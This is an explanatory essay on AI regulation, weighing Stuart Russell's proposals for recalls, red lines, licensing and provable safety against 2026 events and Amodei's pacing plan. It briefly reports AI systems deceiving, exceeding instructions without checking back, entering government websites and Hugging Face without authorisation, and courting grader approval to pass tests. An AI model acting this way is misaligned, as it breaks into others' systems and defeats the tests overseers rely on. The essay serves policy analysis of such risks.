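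The EU AI Act already lets national authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. The European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to restrict or recall it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. These powers depend on an official assessment of risk or non-compliance. Russell's rules would leave officials less discretion, because a listed behaviour would itself trigger the recall.

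### Fable 5 and Astra

The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its government forced a widely used model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

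The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to lose, but its argument is sound. As with defamation, if one failure is enough for a recall, no current model can stay on the market.

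The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions and the company accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after going offline. Russell's process would have required a published rule, a reported violation and proof that it would not recur, whereas the government issued an unexplained order and negotiated privately. The episode still supports his point about incentives, since a company that could not sell its best model quickly found the resources to make it safer. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

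On 28 September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay. The public never got version 6.1, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, only a few weeks after the planned release.

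Recall could not have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had never put it on the market. This is a serious gap in Russell's proposal. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. Earlier in the year, one of its internal research models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* recounts. Breaking into other computers is on Russell's list of red lines, but the threat of losing sales is a weak deterrent when the company isn't selling the system. The termination obligation would apply if the law covered systems in development as well as products.

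### The case for an agency

Russell considered licensing providers and registering systems necessary for effective regulation, since a regulator can't recall a system it doesn't know about. Registration would cover hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He argued that these requirements need not be burdensome. He pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit and the government requires training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open each year.

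The comparison with restaurants shows that permits don't have to keep newcomers out. But a restaurant inspector knows what temperature a refrigerator should be, and nobody has an equivalent checklist for an advanced AI model. Registration avoids this problem because it only requires a record of which models exist and who is responsible for them.

Russell gave four reasons for a new federal agency to administer these rules. It would bring expertise in AI into the government. It could write rules faster than Congress can pass laws; he noted that the EU had to add a section to its AI Act because the original draft had not anticipated LLMs. It would let the United States take part in international negotiations more effectively than a collection of agencies and committees could. And if AI becomes as large a part of the economy as he expected, the country will need such an agency eventually. The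 argument about speed is the most persuasive, and the three years since have strengthened it. The last argument is a reason to create an agency at some point, but not necessarily now.

Amodei told the senators that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast. Blumenthal wanted an agency but worried that it would become captive to the industry, as he said agencies often do. He proposed a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a company sue it without waiting for a regulator. All three witnesses nodded. The Walters case suggests that access to a court is not enough. Congress would also have to specify what companies owe to people their systems harm, and whether a warning to users is a defence.

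Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against licensing in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the cost of training a given level of capability keeps falling, so a government would have to police more and more developers, and missing even one could defeat the purpose. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. If thousands of applications then depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen the defences of the targets of attacks, such as computer networks.

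They are probably right that licensing can't keep a capability scarce for long. Licensing can still help at the frontier, where training remains expensive and few companies compete, because it gives everyone else some time to prepare defences. How much this helps depends on how quickly others catch up. Their point about concentration is harder to answer. It was also Hawley's main worry at the hearing, and Bengio's proposal to reserve some licences for organisations with public-interest goals would only partly address it.

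In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that such proposals often don't fit the harm they are meant to prevent, or advance one goal at the expense of another. Russell's list is open to both criticisms. Licensing AI developers is an indirect way to protect people's reputations, and a rule against any false accusation would make a chatbot less useful to a journalist investigating real fraud. These problems are a better reason to handle the items on his list separately than to do without an agency. Courts could handle defamation under a clearer law, while a specialised regulator dealt with self-replication and hacking.

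### Bills since the hearing

In September 2023, six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included much of what the witnesses had asked for. The framework, which Congress did not enact, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, and a right for people to sue over harms.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, dropped the idea of a new agency. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and forbid companies to deploy a model without taking part in the testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. This approach is closer to Amodei's position than to Russell's. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence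 Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Neither bill has become law.

In June, while Fable 5 was offline, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But on 19 November President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he allowed that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, according to Bloomberg. Until Congress legislates, officials who want a dangerous model off the market must rely on the company's cooperation or on laws written for other purposes.

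## Proof of safety before deployment

In addition to recalls, which come after a system has misbehaved, Russell wanted a check before release. He argued in his written testimony that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must all show that their products meet stated safety criteria before anyone can sell them. He accepted that providers might be unable to show this ("If that's not possible, so be it").

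The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. A company can sell a model that no one understands if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it safe. Since developers can't explain most of what happens inside an LLM, the choice between these rules would determine whether many models could be sold.

Russell admitted, however, that in 2023 nobody could write such a criterion for the risk of extinction, or for the weaker systems that might lead to it. Regulators can prescribe an approved design for a standard nuclear reactor, but they could not do so for AI. Developers mostly made models safer after building them, for example by having people rank a model's answers and training it to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Russell compared such methods to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

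He therefore proposed that providers first be required to keep their systems within the red lines. Governments could make proof of safety compulsory later, once researchers had developed provably safe AI, meaning AI that a mathematical proof, and not only testing, showed to satisfy a stated safety property.

### Why testing is not enough

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Russell said he preferred mathematical guarantees to "best-effort guarantees" and gave nuclear power as his example. By his account, designers once had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and the standard later rose to a million years and then 10 million. The 10-million-year figure is closer to designers' calculations for the newest reactors than to American regulators' benchmark for core damage, which is still about one in 10,000 a year.

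Russell wants a stricter limit for superintelligent AI. In a September 2026 Guardian article, he repeated his figure of about one in 100 million a year, this time for the risk of losing control, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article.

Testing alone can't support such a figure. If a system has the same small chance p of failing in each year of operation, independently of other years, its chance of running n years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in 300 system-years can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 100 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million a year would take 300 million system-years without a failure.

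A company running 300 million copies of a model could collect 300 million years of experience in one year. But the copies would all have the same parameters, so a flaw that appears only in a rare situation could go unnoticed and then affect all of them at once. The first failure might also be the catastrophe. And a model that pursues its grader's approval, like the late versions of o3, can pass every test in which the grader rewards good behaviour. Even 300 million years is too little if many developers deploy such systems, because Russell's limit applies to the total risk to humanity. If a million systems each had an independent one in 100 million chance of failing per year, the combined risk would be about 1% a year.

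Nuclear engineers can't run a reactor for 10 million years to see how often it fails, so they measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail and calculate how often enough of them would fail together. If three independent pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, all three fail together once in a billion. This method greatly underestimates the risk when one event can disable several parts at once, as the 2011 tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had at least five major core accidents, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors in those accidents were older designs, but the record is a good reason to distrust very small calculated risks.

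Aviation has a similar problem with software. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but in 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could test flight software long enough to demonstrate this. Regulators instead inspect how carefully a company writes and checks its code. Mathematical proof would therefore go further than the aircraft certification Russell often cites.

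### Programs that carry their own proof

Russell listed four lines of research that might produce AI that is safe by design:

- Some researchers try to make machines learn what people want. In Russell's own version, assistance games, the machine must satisfy a person's preferences without knowing in advance what they are, which gives it a reason to ask questions and to let the person switch it off.
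- Formal oracles would reason only by sound rules of logic or probability. Russell said they could not give incorrect answers, though that holds only if their premises are correct.
- "Well-founded" AI would consist of components with precise meanings, so that engineers could work out the behaviour of the whole from its parts.
- Formal methods, an established branch of computer science, prove that programs meet their specifications. Russell complained that the field had little overlap with AI research.

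He also cited proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The owner of a computer publishes a safety rule, and a programmer who wants to run a program on it attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule. The computer works out from the code what must be true for the program to be safe. It then checks that the attached proof establishes this, and doesn't run the program if any step fails. The owner doesn't need to trust the programmer or whoever delivered the file.

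Suppose the rule is that a program may read only its own memory, and the program adds up ten numbers stored there in positions 0 to 9. It sets a counter to 0. As long as the counter is below 10, it adds the number in the position given by the counter, then raises the counter by 1. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program reads a number only after checking that the counter is below 10, so every position it reads is between 0 and 9, which proves that it follows the rule.

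If an attacker changes "below 10" to "below 11", the program would also read position 10, which might hold part of someone's password. The old proof no longer fits the new code, so the computer rejects the program. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The proof covers only the stated rule, so the program might still add up the wrong list.

Russell wanted to build this check into hardware. Bad actors won't submit their software for inspection, and he thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. At first, a chip might check only that an authorised producer had cryptographically signed a program, as many browsers already do. Later it would require a proof, and no authority would have to decide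 who may write software. Russell's computers would run only software that came with evidence of its safety, instead of anything not recognised as malicious, as computers do now. He admitted that the change would take a huge effort, but thought vendors could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products only for the new machines.

This plan works less well for LLMs than for ordinary programs. A computer treats a model's parameters as data, and a fairly short program does the arithmetic on them. A chip could verify a proof that this program never misuses memory, but the program could still run a model that designs nerve agents. The chip would have to check the parameters as well, and nobody knows how to prove much about those. The chip could require signed parameters, but then someone would have to decide whose models to sign, and that would be the licensing authority Russell hoped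 to avoid. People could also still run any model on the chips they already own.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, developed the idea further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

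For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values wherever doctors are unsure. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that the system's doses keep the risk below that limit for every patient the model describes.

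Doctors can say how low is dangerous, but nobody can define harm in general. An incomplete definition brings back the King Midas problem, because a system could satisfy every clause and still destroy something the drafters forgot. Narrow specifications are still useful, and "never copy yourself to another computer" is far easier to formalise than "never hurt anyone". But relying on such rules means returning to the red lines of 2023, which Russell himself called necessary but not sufficient.

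The world model is a harder problem. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For many of the worst threats, such as engineered diseases, no one has close to an adequate model. Supporters suggest conservative models that allow for everything scientists don't know. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, without anyone having to model the human body, but it would also refuse harmless new sequences. That restriction is acceptable in a laboratory machine, but an assistant that could do only what someone had approved in advance would hardly be general-purpose.

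The size of the networks is another obstacle. Existing tools can prove, for example, that small changes to a particular image won't alter how a network classifies it. But these networks are thousands of times smaller than the largest LLMs, and the property is much simpler than honesty. One alternative is to leave the LLM unverified and check its output. If it writes a program with a proof attached, a checker can verify the proof even if the LLM is untrustworthy.

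Formal verification has become much more practical. People once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, but AI is now good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's newest models needed only 30 hours to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem. The effort of finding proofs was long the main practical objection to formal methods, and that effort is falling quickly.

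But a proof of this kind is about the program, not the AI that wrote it. It might show that the program can't read other programs' memory, which is the same kind of property as in the example of the ten numbers. Such a proof would be valuable because it would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into a computer, but it can't show whether an AI will try.

For the models themselves, developers still rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For example, Anthropic relied on limits to what Mythos 5 could do when it judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. Nobody could derive a figure like one in 100 million from a safety case that depends on a model's weaknesses, and the argument stops working when the next model no longer has them.

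### Amodei's safety car and Russell's aircraft

In 2023, Amodei asked for safety tests before release, but by 2026 he no longer thought such tests were enough. In July 2026, he and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should now slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

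He compared this to Formula One, where a safety car makes the drivers slow down without ending the race. According to InternetUA, his plan would place independent evaluators inside the companies, set common standards for leading developers in democracies, possibly backed by law, and try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the essay, as did Elon Musk.

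Russell replied that the safety car was the wrong metaphor. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, and if that takes more than a year, the manufacturer waits. He compared the alternative to Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He also noticed that Amodei partly agreed with him, since the essay says that a model reaching a given level of capability should need certificates showing that it meets specific safety criteria. Russell considered this much the same as red lines.

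Amodei and Russell still differ over what happens if no one can meet the criteria. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Russell thinks humanity is entitled to stop, whatever investors have already spent. He also rejects the odds of one in ten or one in five that he says some AI executives give for losing control.

Russell is right that a time limit is the wrong kind of limit, because a delay ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. One step, a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, made headlines (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until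 its filters against misuse improve. This pause is closer to what Russell wants because its end depends on a result, although Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough.

In the same essay Amodei objected to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems. That objection doesn't count against a numerical limit. Regulators set one for reactor designers to meet because a reactor's risk also depends on its design.

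Like recall, a certificate required only before sale does nothing about a model that breaks into other computers while its developer is still testing it. It would also come too late for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors inside the company. To cover these cases, regulators would have to approve training runs and internal use, when there may be no finished system to examine. Pacing would partly make up for this weakness. Certification also can't begin until someone writes the missing criterion, and slower progress would give researchers more time to do it.

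### The price of waiting

Amodei gives a personal reason for not waiting too long. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

By a rough calculation, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. One percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, and about 60 million people die each year, so this holds even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths. If the risk is one in ten, the lower of the odds Russell attributes to AI executives, the delay would have to remove a tenth of it to achieve that cut.

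The result changes when the risk is already small. A one in 100,000 chance of extinction each year equals 80,000 expected deaths a year, or 8 million over a century. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, waiting one more year to remove that risk would mean about 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Russell's limit is a thousand times stricter. This comparison makes it hard to defend unless one gives great weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, or thinks that companies may not risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

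Competition complicates this further. AI leaders believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Russell told NDTV that leading chief executives privately say they wish they could stop, and that only Amodei had said so publicly. In 2023 he told the senators that the threat from China was "slightly overstated". He had just visited China's main AGI institutions and found mostly inferior copies of American systems. He said that about 40 of 50 award-winning Chinese startups sold mainly to state security.

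That assessment is out of date, because Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models. American companies still have stronger models, but a year spent waiting for a certificate could use up their lead. If Chinese developers still learn a good deal by copying the leaders, they would also slow down somewhat when the leaders did, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

A certification law has an advantage over a voluntary slowdown because it can cover foreign products. Airbus needs American approval to sell planes to American airlines, and a Chinese AI company could similarly need approval to sell a model in the United States. The law wouldn't affect the AI that China uses at home, so Russell relies on international agreement for that. He argued in 2023 that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and that countries had cooperated on nuclear safety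 and ozone-damaging chemicals.

Russell also told the senators that there is "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation". That is too strong, since drug trials take years and some patients die waiting. His argument is stronger over the long term, because accidents can cost an industry more than precautions would have. John Thornhill's Straits Times column *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) similarly warns that a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation.

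Russell's example is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing rushed the plane to market, and two crashes killed 346 people. By his figures, the company lost about $80 billion, while Airbus took the lead in commercial aviation. The plane was certified, although Russell says that Boeing bypassed certification. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing misled the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could be similarly misled if they saw only what the companies chose to show them. A government certifier would therefore need the legal power to demand unpublished evidence.
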